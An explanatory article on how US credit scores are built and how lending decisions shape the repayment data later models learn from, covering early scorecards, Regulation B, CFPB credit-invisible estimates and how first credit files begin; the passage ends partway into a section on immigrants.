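# How Credit Scoring Shaped the Data It Later Learned From, and What That Means for AI Systems

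## What a credit file and a credit score are

A credit score is a number that ranks people by their predicted chance of falling seriously behind on a debt. In the United States, the data comes from three nationwide credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. A bureau's record on one person is that person's credit file, which covers accounts, balances, payments, debts in collection and inquiries from lenders. Two families of scores, FICO and VantageScore, dominate the market. The Fair Isaac Corporation, now FICO, began scoring borrowers in the 1950s, and the three bureaus created VantageScore in 2006 to compete with it. Lenders use the scores to decide whom to lend to and at what price. Landlords, insurers and phone companies use them too.

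The people who build a credit score use past borrowers' repayment records to learn how to estimate risk. Scores then help lenders decide who gets a loan, which affects whose repayment the credit bureaus record.

### From a first account to a first score

Dana, an invented 22-year-old, has a job, pays her rent and phone bill on time and has never borrowed. The credit bureaus probably hold nothing on her. *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* (Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2023) explains that no general law requires companies to send data to the bureaus. Federal student loans are an exception, because their servicers must report. Tens of thousands of firms report every month by choice, under commercial contracts with one or more bureaus. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the main federal law here, requires only that the data they send is accurate and includes certain items, such as the credit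 limit. One economic explanation for this voluntary reporting is a "give to get" rule, under which a lender may see the shared data only if it contributes its own.

That bargain probably matters little to a hospital or a power company, since neither is a lender. Such firms mostly do not report customers who pay. But when a customer stops paying, the firm may sell the debt to a collection agency or hire one to collect it, and some agencies do report, so many bills first appear in a credit file as collections. Gibbs and colleagues describe medical debt as the typical case, though the bureaus now include less of it. Since July 2022 they have waited until an unpaid medical debt is a year old before listing it, and since April 2023 they have left out those of $500 or less. If Dana pays her phone bill for four years, her file stays empty, but if she then misses a few payments, its first entry may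 be a collection that can stay there for seven years.

In March Dana applies for a credit card. The card company requests her file, and the bureau records the request as a "hard" inquiry, which stays visible for two years. The entry shows only the date and the company's name, not whether the company approved her. If it turned her down, her file would contain no other record of the application.

The card company approves Dana and starts reporting a tradeline, the industry's word for one account in a credit file. The tradeline includes the opening date, the limit, the balance and a payment status that runs from current through 30, 60, 90 and 120 days late. She still has no FICO score. FICO's *Introduction to Credit Scoring* lists three minimum requirements for one: an account that has been open for at least six months, an account that a lender has reported within the past six months, and no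 sign in the file that the person has died. A single account can meet the first two, according to myFICO's *What are the minimum requirements for a FICO® Score?*, so Dana's card is enough, and her first FICO score can appear in September.

By then she has been in three of the four situations that matter below. The terms for these situations come from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB’s credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) gives their current form.

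Until March, Dana was credit invisible, meaning she had no credit file. Kambara counts a file that contains only inquiries as no file, so she would have stayed credit invisible if her application had been refused. From March to September she was "insufficient unscored" because her file had too little payment history for the model to score. Since September she has had a thin file with a score. Her three-digit score looks like anyone else's, though it is based on one card. If she later closes the card and borrows nothing more, her file will remain for years but become "stale unscored" without new reports. At the end of 2020, about one adult in eight was either credit invisible or in one of the two unscored groups.

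The boundaries between these groups depend on the scoring model. VantageScore scores people whose only accounts are less than six months old, files with no update in the past six months, and files that contain collections or public records but no credit account. FICO defends its stricter rule on grounds of accuracy. In a post on its minimum criteria, it divides people with stale files into two groups. The "credit retired" have a median age of 73, mostly clean records and little interest in new loans. The younger group has a median age of 43 and lost access to credit after financial trouble. FICO estimates that 94 percent of the younger group would score 620 or below if it relaxed the rule, and so would gain little from having a score. This estimate is somewhat awkward because it relies on a benchmark score computed from the kind of old and sparse data that FICO calls unreliable. Both companies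 also have a commercial interest in the question because they sell scores.

Mortgage lenders who sell loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages in bulk, may now use either the older "Classic" FICO or VantageScore 4.0. Rodriguez (2026), in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*, reports the company's own figures, which show VantageScore's share of securitized mortgages rising from 5 percent in September 2026 to more than 20 percent in October. A newer FICO model, 10T, should be in full use by September 2028. For now, the lender's choice of model can determine whether someone with a very new or very old file has a score.

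### How developers train a score

The developer needs credit files from two dates. The features come from the earlier files and include missed payments, the share of available credit in use, the age of the oldest account and the number of recent inquiries. The later files show the outcome, which is whether the person defaulted. Gibbs and colleagues give the usual definition of default as 90 days past due at some point in the following 24 months. The developer then fits a model, typically a logistic regression, that turns the features into a probability of default. VantageScore built version 4.0 from 45 million anonymized files, 15 million from each bureau, with behavior from 2014 to 2016, according to its *Lender FAQs*. The time between the two dates can vary. For a 2007 study, the Federal Reserve built its own scoring model from records 18 months apart.

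The last step puts the probability on a convenient scale, usually 300 to 850. Scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the odds of repayment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

score = 480 + 40 × log₂(odds of repaying).

On one scale, a score of 600 means odds of 8 to 1 that the borrower will repay, and every 40 points doubles the odds. How much a 100-point fall raises the chance of default depends on the starting score. A fall from 800 to 700 raises it from 0.4 to 2.2 percent, while a fall from 600 to 500 raises it from 11 to 41 percent.

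The features all come from the credit file. FICO bases about 35 percent of its score on payment history and about 30 percent on amounts owed, with the rest based on the length of the history, new credit and the mix of account types. Income and savings play no part, although a lender may look at income separately. People may therefore need credit to build credit. The outcome that a model is trained to predict also depends on earlier lending. Dana could not have been a training example in February, because she had no debt to fall behind on. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes exist only for the cases that an earlier decision allowed.

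### From score to decision

Each lender chooses its own cutoff, a score below which it turns applications down, and often several further thresholds for pricing loans. FICO gives the example of one lender that offers its lowest rates for scores above 730 and another that requires scores above 760.

For a long time the best-known cutoff in American mortgages was 620, the minimum in Desktop Underwriter, the software that checks loans against Fannie Mae's standards. On the invented scale above, a person at 620 has an 8.1 percent chance of default and a person at 619 has an 8.3 percent chance. Under a strict cutoff, only the person at 620 gets a loan and the chance to build a repayment record with it. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) announced that the software's own risk assessment would replace the 620 minimum for new applications from November 16,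 2025. That assessment still uses the credit report, along with facts from the loan application. Having no credit file can still add requirements. Under Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025), when no borrower on a loan has a reported account, the lender may have to document a nontraditional credit history or make sure the borrowers take a homebuyer course.

### Two ways to judge a score

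AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two borrowers with scores of 560 and 640 defaulted and three with scores of 600, 680 and 720 repaid, there are six pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. The defaulter has the lower score in every pair except 640 and 600, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Subtracting 100 points from every score would not change the AUC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

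A credit score is calibrated if people with the same score default at the same rate, whatever group they belong to. Suppose 600 borrowers in group A and 400 in group B all score 640. If 60 people in A and 40 in B default, the rate is 10 percent in both groups and the score is calibrated at 640. If 80 people in B default instead, the rate in B is 20 percent, and a lender who treats every 640 alike underestimates the risk in that group.

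A score can pass the calibration test and still be nearly useless for one group. Suppose the files in group B are so thin that the model gives all 400 people the same score of 640, and 10 percent of them default. Calibration holds, but the AUC within group B is 0.5. A lender with a cutoff of 660 would refuse the whole group, including the 360 who would have repaid. VantageScore tests whether people with similar scores have similar default rates, and reports no statistical bias against any protected group. That is a test of calibration, so a score could pass it and still hardly separate the good risks from the bad ones within a group.

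### The loop

With these parts in place, the cycle runs as follows.

1. Score: a model computes a score from what the credit file holds today.
2. Decision: a lender compares the score with its cutoff and approves or refuses.
3. Loan or no loan: the approved applicant borrows, and the refused applicant does not.
4. Record or no record: the loan becomes a tradeline with a monthly payment status, while the refusal leaves at most an inquiry.
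5. Next model: developers collect the files, fit a new model to the outcomes in them, and lenders use its scores at step 1.

A refused applicant can still add to their credit file. Another lender with a lower cutoff may accept them, and someone who already has three accounts keeps producing payment records even if a fourth application is refused. The cycle is strongest for people like Dana in February, who have no other accounts.

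It is also only one of several ways in which a lending decision can come back to the system that made it. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, borrow from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of interacting processes that change over time. They break automated decision-making into components and ask which of them a decision can alter. They arrive at five feedback loops, and lending can contain all of them:

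- In the sampling loop, a decision changes who turns up: people who expect a refusal stop applying.
- In the feature loop, it changes what the file shows about a person: a repaid loan raises the score and a default lowers it.
- In the outcome loop, it changes whether the person repays: a lender charges a risky applicant a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely.
- In the machine-learning model loop, it changes the training set: only approved applicants add a repayment outcome to it.
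- In the individual loop, it changes the person's actual ability to repay: a car loan may make a better job possible, or the debt may drain a household's savings.

The numbered cycle above is the machine-learning model loop. It would disappear if developers saw repayment outcomes regardless of the lending decision, but a rejected applicant has no loan to repay. The outcome and individual loops are different because the decision changes the behavior that the score is supposed to predict, an effect known as performative prediction.

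Pagan and colleagues derived the five loops from this breakdown into components and then checked them against 24 papers on automated decisions, so researchers can use the classification to decide where to look in lending, but it doesn't measure how strong each loop is there. They also link the loops to different errors. The sampling and model loops can make the data unrepresentative, the feature and outcome loops can distort what the data measure, and the individual loop can turn past unfairness into real differences between people.

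Feedback does not always make these errors worse. In a simulated recommender system, Pagan and colleagues started with features that understated one group's interest in an item. As the system made recommendations and logged the responses, the features grew more accurate and the bias disappeared. Similarly, if a lender approves a borrower whose first score is too low, each on-time payment adds evidence in her favor and can help correct the score.

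## How the first scorecards learned from past borrowers

Economists described the gap in lending data years before anyone sold a credit score. In 1940 and 1941, the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private American research organization, published two studies of who repaid small installment loans. Both used loans that lenders had approved, and both warned about what those loans could not show.

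### Good loans and bad loans

*Scope and Purpose of the Study* (Durand, 1941) describes the better known of the two, which covered about 7,200 loans from 37 lenders, mostly banks and finance companies. Few of the borrowers were very poor, because lenders turned away applicants below a minimum income.

Lenders have many good loans and few bad ones, so a random draw of 200 might contain only ten bad loans. David Durand therefore asked each lender for roughly equal numbers of both. His *How Risks Can Be Studied* (1941) works through an example with 100 good and 100 bad loans from a New England bank, sorted by how long the borrower had worked in the same occupation.

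| Years in occupation | Good loans (%) | Bad loans (%) | Ratio of bad to good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 | 22.2 | 30.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 to 6 | 19.2 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 to 10 | 13.1 | 18.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 or more | 45.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 |

A ratio above 1 means the group is a worse risk than average. Borrowers with less than ten years in their occupation made up 78.0 percent of the bad loans and 54.5 percent of the good ones. Durand called the difference, 23.5 points, the efficiency index. The index would be 0 for a factor unrelated to repayment and 100 for one that perfectly separated good loans from bad.

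A low index is hard to interpret, however, because loan officers had already used many of these factors to choose the borrowers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people with new jobs apply to a bank. 900 of them have nothing else in their favor and would default 20 percent of the time. The other 100 have a reliable co-signer and would default 4 percent of the time, the same rate as applicants with long-held jobs. The bank lends only to the 100. Borrowers with new jobs and borrowers with long-held jobs then default equally often in the bank's files, so job tenure has an index of 0. If the bank concluded that tenure didn't matter and stopped asking about it, it would lend to the other 900 too. Durand warned against this mistake. He said a low index meant that lenders would gain nothing by weighing a factor more heavily, but it gave them no reason to weigh it less.

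If the 900 applicants the bank turned away would also have defaulted only 4 percent of the time, its files would look exactly the same, so it could not tell from them that it was rejecting good customers.

In *Factors Affecting Credit Risk in Personal Lending* (1940), John Chapman studied 2,765 borrowers at 21 banks. He wrote that the results might show whether the banks should have been more selective, but not whether they should have been less selective, because nobody could measure how many rejected applicants would have repaid. He also looked at why one big-city bank had rejected 1,713 applicants. About half had already borrowed too much or had what the bank called a weak statement, which mostly meant a low income, unstable work or an unsatisfactory co-signer. Chapman was trying to measure how these traits, among others, affected repayment, so the rejections could distort his comparison.

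As a remedy, both men proposed that a lender that wanted to reach new kinds of customers could make experimental loans to people it normally refused, see who repaid, and then reset its standards. Durand conceded that this might raise losses for a while, and suggested that a lender could instead learn from a competitor that had already relaxed its standards. He considered any study of past loans to be of "distinctly limited" value to a lender that wanted to expand.

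### Scorecards from ledger cards

It is unclear how much Durand influenced the lenders who later adopted scoring, according to *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007). The sociologist Martha Poon interviewed former employees of Fair, Isaac & Company, now called FICO. William Fair and Earl Isaac founded the firm in California in 1956 to solve business problems with mathematics. They wrote to fifty large lenders to explain their idea for selecting borrowers, and only American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis, replied. Fair, Isaac installed its first scorecards there in 1958 and had a system for the company's 800 offices by 1960.

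The scorecard was a printed card. A clerk asked the applicant each question, found the answer on the card and wrote down the points beside it. At the end, the clerk added up the points. The designers had also considered multiplication, but clerks without calculators found it difficult.

To set the points, Fair, Isaac's analysts traveled to a few branch offices that the lender's managers considered representative. They pulled the handwritten ledger cards of past customers and looked for accounts old enough to have a clear outcome. Each file supplied both the application and the outcome. Depending on the lender's policy, an account could count as "bad" after a single missed payment or after three months without any payment. The analysts photographed the files page by page and shipped the film to California, where women working at home for a few cents per file translated the handwriting into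 codes for punch cards.

The cards held no payment records for people the lender had refused. Poon concludes that early scorecards mechanically replicated a lender's earlier choices, although they drew finer distinctions among the people it had accepted. If a finance company had always lent to factory workers and seldom to waitresses, its scorecard could use thousands of histories to improve on a loan officer's ranking of factory workers, but its points for waitresses would depend on the few whom an officer had approved.

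Each scorecard was developed for one lender, at a cost of roughly $32,000, and Fair, Isaac did not consider it valid anywhere else. The same applicant could therefore be a good risk at one company and a poor one at another. Poon's later dissertation, *What Lenders See* (2012), describes this risk as attached to the application rather than to the applicant. Around 1981 the retailer Sears went further and estimated a separate model for each of its two charge-card plans at each of its roughly 900 stores, about 1,800 models in all, according to *An Examination of the Conceptual Issues Involved in Developing Credit Scoring Models*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Reichert, Cho and Wagner.

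### What the law asked about the sample

By then federal law had begun to regulate how lenders built these models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 first barred lenders from considering sex or marital status. After further hearings, Congress extended the ban to race, color, religion, national origin, age and the receipt of public assistance. Lenders could still use age in a scoring system that was empirically derived and statistically sound, a standard the Federal Reserve Board defined in Regulation B, which implements the act.

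According to Reichert and colleagues, the test at the time required the lender to build the system from its whole population of applicants or from a proper sample that included both accepted and rejected ones. Before using the system, the lender had to show that the scores separated creditworthy from uncreditworthy applicants at a statistically significant rate. It then had to repeat the validation from time to time, though the Board did not specify a significance level or how often to revalidate.

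The first requirement addressed the problem that Chapman had raised, but it could not solve it. A lender could add rejected applications to the sample, but it had no repayment records for them. It could estimate the missing outcomes, a practice now called reject inference, or treat rejection as an outcome in itself. Reichert and colleagues used a sample of 405 loans and 243 rejected applications from one bank, and reported an argument that models should generally have three groups: good borrowers, bad borrowers and applicants the bank had turned down. Such a model represents everyone who applied, but for the third group it learns whom the bank used to refuse, not whether those people would have repaid.

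According to *credit scoring systems under reg b*, a guide from the trade site BankersOnline, a system that fails the test is still legal, but it counts as "judgmental" and loses the special permission to consider age. Another of the site's guides, *When You Use Credit Scores*, explains that bureau scores leave age out and so fall outside the definition altogether. The rule that addressed rejected applicants therefore did not apply to the scores that most lenders came to use.

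Even so, the act probably encouraged scoring. A lender with a scorecard could show a regulator a formula that contained neither race nor sex, while a lender that relied on its officers' judgement had nothing comparable. Poon argues that scoring did so well under a law that scorecard makers had resisted because of this practical advantage, not because people agreed that scoring was fairer.

### Capon's objection and the industry's case

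In *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants* (1978), the business scholar Noel Capon argued that a point system could be objective and still let creditors discriminate arbitrarily against individuals. His examples were the points that retailers gave for two customer characteristics. Suppose, for illustration, that renters as a group default more often. A scorecard may then take points from every renter, so that one who has never missed a payment loses points because of what other people did, even though the lender treats all renters alike. In 1982, Capon published a wider critique that included questions of public policy.

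The industry had made its case to Congress before Capon wrote. Poon recounts how Fair, Isaac and its customers argued that banning useful variables would make credit decisions less accurate and therefore less just, but Congress banned them anyway. Fair, Isaac's defenders were still making the same argument decades later. Fishelson-Holstine, then the firm's vice president of research, wrote in *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations* (2004) that scorecards use only factors with a proven relation to repayment. She also pointed out that loan officers often applied "knock-out" rules, which ended an application over a single weakness, whereas a scorecard let strengths make up for weaknesses.

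This is a good answer to anyone who would prefer to go back to loan officers. It is a weaker answer to Capon, who objects that a score can be accurate on average and still misjudge an individual. The evidence that a factor matters also comes mainly from people who received loans, so Durand's problem applies here too.

A national commission on consumer finance had offered a different defense in 1972. It argued that competition would limit unfair refusals, because if one lender misjudged and rejected a good customer, another would probably accept them. That argument depends on lenders not all misjudging the same customers.

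### One score for many lenders

In the late 1970s, Fair, Isaac began building scorecards from credit bureau files alone. Banks wanted to mail credit card offers to people who had not applied, so they needed a score that did not depend on an application form. The first version, PreScore, was custom-built for each bank. Then, at its clients' request, the firm built a general version from a sample of each bureau's files, and lenders paid to use it at the bureau. Small or new lenders with too few past loans to build their own scorecards could now buy scores.

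Fair, Isaac had long maintained that a good scorecard had to be custom-made. *The flat-maximum effect and generic linear scoring models* tested a general alternative on ten credit unions in the southeastern United States. It averaged the weights from five credit unions' scorecards and applied the result to the other five. The averaged scorecard performed almost as well as the models built specially for them. The sample is small and from one region, but the finding suggests that lenders lost little accuracy by giving up custom scorecards, which helps explain why a general score could compete.

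The first mass-marketed bureau scores appeared in 1987, and Fair, Isaac released its general risk score in 1989. By 1991 it had a version at all three bureaus, scaled so that a given number meant the same risk at each. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac recommended the scores to mortgage lenders in 1995. Some lenders had doubts, and Fair, Isaac held seminars to answer them. American Banker's *Fair, Isaac Accents the Positive of Credit Scoring* describes one where a company representative said the scores avoided overt discrimination because they used only financial data. But she acknowledged that they might discriminate inadvertently, because credit files left out family loans, furniture rental agreements and utility payments.

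Bureau data partly eased the sampling problem. If Sears refused someone and a finance company accepted her, the bureau could record how she repaid the finance company, and the next score could use that record. In effect, this put into practice Durand's suggestion of learning from a less strict competitor. But it works only when lenders disagree about whom to accept.

Suppose that three lenders each refuse 30 of the same 100 applicants. If their reasons are unrelated, only about 3 people are refused by all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent). The other 97 can borrow from at least one lender and produce a repayment record. If all three lenders use the same score and cutoff, they refuse the same 30 people, and none of the 30 produces a record with any of them.

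Real lenders fall somewhere between these extremes. They set different cutoffs, and large banks combine bureau scores with their own models. But Poon describes lenders who could now see the market and each person in it in exactly the same way. Many mortgage lenders also shared a cutoff, because Fannie Mae's software long applied a minimum score of 620. To a smaller degree, one lender's decision could also affect the next, because the inquiry from an unsuccessful application could slightly lower the score that the next lender saw. Poon worked from interviews and documents, not application records, so she explains how lenders could come to refuse the same people but doesn't measure how often they did.

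### Whether scoring widened access

Lenders also used the same shared score to send offers to people they had never met. Before PreScore, banks chose whom to mail by applying a long list of absolute requirements and dropping anyone who failed one. With a score, a bank could lower its cutoff a little at a time and watch the results. Fishelson-Holstine reports that a typical lender that moved from judgement to scoring could approve 20 to 30 percent more applicants with the same losses, or cut its losses by 20 to 30 percent with the same approval rate. These figures come from the company that sold the scorecards, and it is unclear from them who the additional borrowers were. Some may have been people whom every lender used to refuse, and others may have moved from one lender to another.

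Congress asked the Federal Reserve Board for an independent assessment of credit scoring. The Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) concluded that credit had become more available over the previous 25 years, both overall and for the major racial and ethnic groups, and that scoring had likely contributed. Scoring made applications quick and cheap to evaluate and let lenders pursue competitors' customers anywhere in the country. The Board found no compelling evidence that scoring had changed access markedly more for one group than for another.

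The Federal Reserve Board had little direct evidence of how scoring affected access to credit. To isolate that effect, researchers would need to compare similar lenders with and without scoring, but by the end of the 1970s, according to Fishelson-Holstine, 60 percent of the largest banks and 70 percent of finance companies already scored at least one type of credit. Comments from the public and the industry offered relatively few specifics, so the Board relied on earlier studies and on indirect evidence from its own household survey. Access to credit grew as scoring spread, but so did interstate banking and the resale of loans to investors, which could also have expanded lending.

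The Board had better data for its other questions, including how borrowers of different races performed at the same score. It used 301,536 credit records from TransUnion. The sample excluded anyone without a file there, so the Board could not use it to study how scoring had affected people who had never managed to start one.

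## How many people have no score, and how credit files begin

Nobody keeps a list of the people missing from the Federal Reserve Board's sample, so the CFPB has to estimate how many there are. Its best-known estimate, from *Credit Invisibles* (Brevoort, Grimm and Kambara, 2015), was that 25.9 million American adults, or 11.0 percent, were credit invisible in December 2010, meaning they had no credit file. In June 2025 Kambara corrected the 2010 figure to 13.5 million, or 5.8 percent, about half the original estimate. The new figure for December 2020 is 7.0 million, or 2.7 percent, and about another 25 million adults had a file but no score.

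| Share of US adults (%) | 2010, as first published | 2010, old data without inquiry-only files | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored | 80.7 | 80.7 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| Stale unscored | 4.1 | 4.1 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| Insufficient unscored | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Credit invisible | 11.0 | 12.0 | 5.8 | 2.7 |

The correction hardly changed the estimated number of adults without a score in 2010, which went from roughly 45 million (19.3 percent) to 43 million (18.4 percent). But it lowered the estimated share of those adults who had no credit file at all from 57 percent to 31 percent. By 2020, that share was about 22 percent.

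### Subtracting files from people

To estimate how many adults had no credit file, Brevoort and colleagues subtracted the number who had one from the number of adults in the 2010 census. They estimated the number with files from the CFPB's Consumer Credit Panel, an anonymized sample of one in every 48 records at one bureau. The sample held 4.91 million records, which implies about 236 million files in total. Since there were 235 million adults, these figures, taken at face value, would mean that every adult had a file.

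This is because some people have several files. When a lender reports a new card with incomplete or mistaken details, the bureau may fail to match it to the customer's existing file and open a second one, called a fragment. To remove the fragments, Brevoort and colleagues dropped every file that had disappeared by December 2014 and every file that still had no year of birth by then. The first rule added 11.7 million people to the credit invisible count and the second added 7.4 million, so most of the original 26 million depended on these two choices. Some of the dropped files may have been a person's only file. About 5 million of the 11.7 million come from files that disappeared without any sign that the bureau had merged them into another.

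Kambara kept this method, so the new figures are also small differences between two large numbers, which makes them sensitive to small errors. If the count of files for 2020 were off by 1 percent, the estimate of 7.0 million credit invisible adults would change by about 2.5 million.

The old count had also treated a file containing only inquiries as a credit file. The correction moved people with such files from the insufficient unscored group to the credit invisible group, which raised the credit invisible share from 11.0 to 12.0 percent.

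The second problem was much larger and worked in the opposite direction. After publishing the 2015 study, the CFPB found that its panel lacked files containing only deferred student loans, only collections or only closed accounts. Because the study calculated the number of people without files by subtraction, it counted everyone with such a file as having none. The CFPB has since replaced the panel with a 2 percent sample that includes these files. With the new data, the credit invisible share for 2010 falls from 12.0 to 5.8 percent, a difference of nearly 15 million people. Of those 6.2 percentage points, 3.5 went to the stale unscored group, 1.8 to the insufficient unscored group and 0.9 to the scored group. That pattern makes sense, since an account that closed years ago produces no new reports and a collection is not a credit account.

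An appendix to *Credit Invisibles* counts about 2.1 million people whose files held only debt collections, although Kambara describes such files as missing from the panel. Perhaps the panel included only some of them, but Kambara does not address the discrepancy.

### Which claims no longer hold

In 2020, about one American adult in 37 had no credit file. The claim that one in ten had none was already wrong for 2010. The number of people without a credit score was close to 45 million in 2010 and about 32 million in 2020. Experian's *New CFPB study highlights need for more inclusive credit data* described all 45 million as credit invisible, which merged people with no file and people with an unscored one.

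The unscored share fell from 12.7 to 9.8 percent over the decade from 2010. American Banker's article on the correction, *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was*, swapped the old and corrected unscored figures for 2010 and so reported a rise from 7.4 to 9.8 percent.

The 2015 breakdowns by income and race are harder to correct. Brevoort and colleagues reported that 28.9 percent of adults in low-income neighborhoods were credit invisible, against 3.6 percent in upper-income ones. The rates were 14.8 percent for Black adults, 15.8 percent for Hispanic, 9.4 percent for White and 9.8 percent for Asian. These rates all came from the faulty panel and must be too high on average. The missing files were probably not spread evenly, so halving every rate would not correct them. If files that contain only collections are more common in low-income neighborhoods, for example, the correction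 would be largest there and the gap between neighborhoods would shrink.

Combining the credit invisible and unscored groups is safer, because the correction raised the national share of people with scores by less than one percentage point. In 2010, about 45 percent of adults in low-income neighborhoods had no score, compared with 8.5 percent in upper-income neighborhoods. The rate was about 28 percent for both Black and Hispanic adults, 16 percent for White adults and 17 percent for Asian adults. The racial figures are still rough, because credit files do not record race. Brevoort and colleagues instead assumed that everyone of the same age in a census tract, a small area of a few thousand people, was equally likely to lack a score. They thought this probably understated the differences between groups.

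Kambara wrote that the CFPB intended to publish new breakdowns by group and location. In August 2026, the CFPB's web page for Kambara's correction still linked only to the national report. The national figures cannot show whether the improvement between 2010 and 2020 reached the groups that were furthest behind.

The correction is also a reason to look for the feedback loop among people with stale files. People who have never managed to open a first account are the obvious victims of a system that requires credit to get credit, but in 2020 more than twice as many adults had a stale file as had no file. Bureaus had once received information about the people with stale files, and then the reports stopped.

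### The first entry in a file

*Becoming Credit Visible* (Brevoort and Kambara, 2017) examines how people first get a credit file. Most young people get one by their late twenties. Even by the 2015 count, which overstated credit invisibility, the credit invisible share fell from 64.5 percent at ages 18 and 19 to 20.2 percent at ages 20 to 24 and 8.9 percent at ages 25 to 29. For most young people, then, it is too strong to call credit invisibility a Catch-22 in which lenders refuse anyone without a history and so nobody can start one, though the paper notes that many people describe it that way.

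To learn how people first get a credit file, Brevoort and Kambara took the files of people who had turned 24 in each year from 2006 to 2016 and looked for the first item a company had reported. For older people, they used five-year age bands and left out anyone who had a file before reaching the band. This gave them about 1.09 million new files, 77 percent of which belonged to people under 25.

The first item on the credit file was a credit card for 37.6 percent of people, a student loan for 15.8 percent, and a retail loan, such as a store card, for 14.1 percent. But 15 percent of files began with something other than a loan, usually a debt in collection. That share varied greatly with neighborhood income.

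| First item in the file (%) | Low income | Moderate | Middle | Upper income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 33.8 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 44.0 |
| Student loan | 12.7 | 13.5 | 16.6 | 17.7 |
| Debt in collection | 21.5 | 16.2 | 11.2 | 6.3 |
| Other non-loan item | 5.6 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

The last two rows together show that 27.1 percent of new files in low-income neighborhoods began with a non-loan item, compared with 7.9 percent in upper-income ones. Brevoort and Kambara estimated that 87 percent of these items were of a type that is always negative, such as a collection or a court record. The rest were types that can help or hurt, such as rent or phone accounts. So more than a fifth of the people who got a file in a low-income neighborhood became visible to lenders through a failure to pay. Having that file may have made it harder for them to borrow than having none.

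A first loan is easier to get with help. In Brevoort and Kambara's sample, 14.9 percent of people opened their first account jointly with someone else. Another 9.6 percent got a file by becoming an authorized user, someone who can use a cardholder's card but isn't liable for the debt. The bureau copies the card's whole history into the new user's file. If a mother adds her 18-year-old daughter to a card she opened 20 years ago, the daughter has 20 years of history almost at once, although some newer scoring models give such accounts less weight.

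In total, about a quarter of people entered through someone else's credit. The share was 30.3 percent in upper-income neighborhoods and 14.9 percent in low-income ones. People with less money have more need of a co-signer, but Brevoort and Kambara suggest that they may know fewer people who could act as one. If so, one generation's access to credit affects the next generation's files even before a lender scores anyone. People who entered as authorized users also inherited longer histories in upper-income neighborhoods, with a median of 2.1 years against 0.6 years in low-income ones.

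Brevoort and Kambara estimate that about 65 percent of people opened their first account without such help. Few of them used a secured card, which requires a cash deposit, so some lenders were evidently willing to lend to people with no credit history. The study could not show how these lenders chose borrowers, because its data covered only people who had obtained a credit file. One possibility is that banks lend to people who already have a checking account with them.

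All these shares come from the panel that lacked some kinds of file. A 24-year-old whose only record was an unpaid phone bill in collection should have been in the study but was probably missing from the data, which would make the share of files that begin with a collection too low. A graduate student with only deferred loans was probably missing too, which would make the student-loan share too low and the collection share too high. In low-income neighborhoods, where collections were the more common starting point, the 27.1 percent is more likely to be too low than too high, but confirming this would require rerunning the study on the new panel.

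The figures are also old, and the ways credit files begin were already changing. Among people under 25, the share of files that began with a student loan rose from around 10 percent in 2006 to more than 26 percent in 2016, according to the CFPB. A smaller share began with a credit card, partly because a 2009 law made it harder for people under 21 to get one. When a file began with a debt in collection, the debt was most often an unpaid medical bill. The bureaus now list fewer of these bills, so fewer files probably begin that way today.

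### Where people without files live

*The Geography of Credit Invisibility* (Brevoort, Clarkberg and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people lack credit files because no lender is nearby, in which case more bank branches might help. In Washington, DC, the five census tracts with the highest rates of credit invisibility all contained a university or bordered a tract that did. Most students soon get a file, so the paper limited its main analysis to adults aged 25 and over. Among these adults, the Washington tracts with the highest rates were mostly in the poorer southeast of the city.

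Nationally, rural areas had the highest rates of credit invisibility, and suburbs had lower rates than the central cities they surrounded. Neighborhood income mattered a great deal in metropolitan areas but much less in rural areas, where even upper-income tracts had rates similar to poorer tracts in big cities. Still, more than two-thirds of credit invisible adults over 25 lived in metropolitan areas, because most people do.

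The rate of credit invisibility varied little with distance to the nearest bank branch. In metropolitan areas, young people who lived further from a branch were somewhat less likely to have started their credit history with a credit card, but this pattern did not appear elsewhere. Having a bank account may matter more than living near a bank. In a 2015 federal survey, 58 percent of consumers with a bank account had held a credit card in the past year, compared with 7 percent of those without one. Income could explain much of that difference, since people with little money are less likely to have a bank account or a credit card.

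This study used the old panel too, so its rates are too high. Its rural and urban rankings could also change if, for example, files containing only closed accounts and unpaid collections are more common in some places than in others. The finding about bank branches is probably more reliable, because the missing files could have hidden a strong effect of distance only if they were concentrated near branches or far from them in a pattern that offset it.

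### Immigrants and the blank file

A blank file is hard to interpret because it may reflect the person's habits or circumstances. Dana, the 22-year-old with no credit history, might have avoided debt out of caution, or lenders might have turned her down because she earned too little. The effect of the blank file itself is easier to isolate among immigrants. Many have borrowed and repaid for years, but American bureaus and lenders generally cannot see foreign credit records, so they start again with a blank file.

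*Immigration and Credit in America* (Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins, 2025) identifies likely immigrants in credit data that do not record birthplace. Until mid-2011, the government issued Social Security numbers in sequence, so the first five digits show roughly when a person received one. Most people born in the United States get theirs in childhood, so someone who first gets one at 21 or later is probably an immigrant. The researchers sent TransUnion a table that converted the digits into years, and TransUnion returned the years without revealing the numbers. Their sample had 6.1 million people born between 1975 and 1987, including 344,261 who had apparently immigrated in their twenties.

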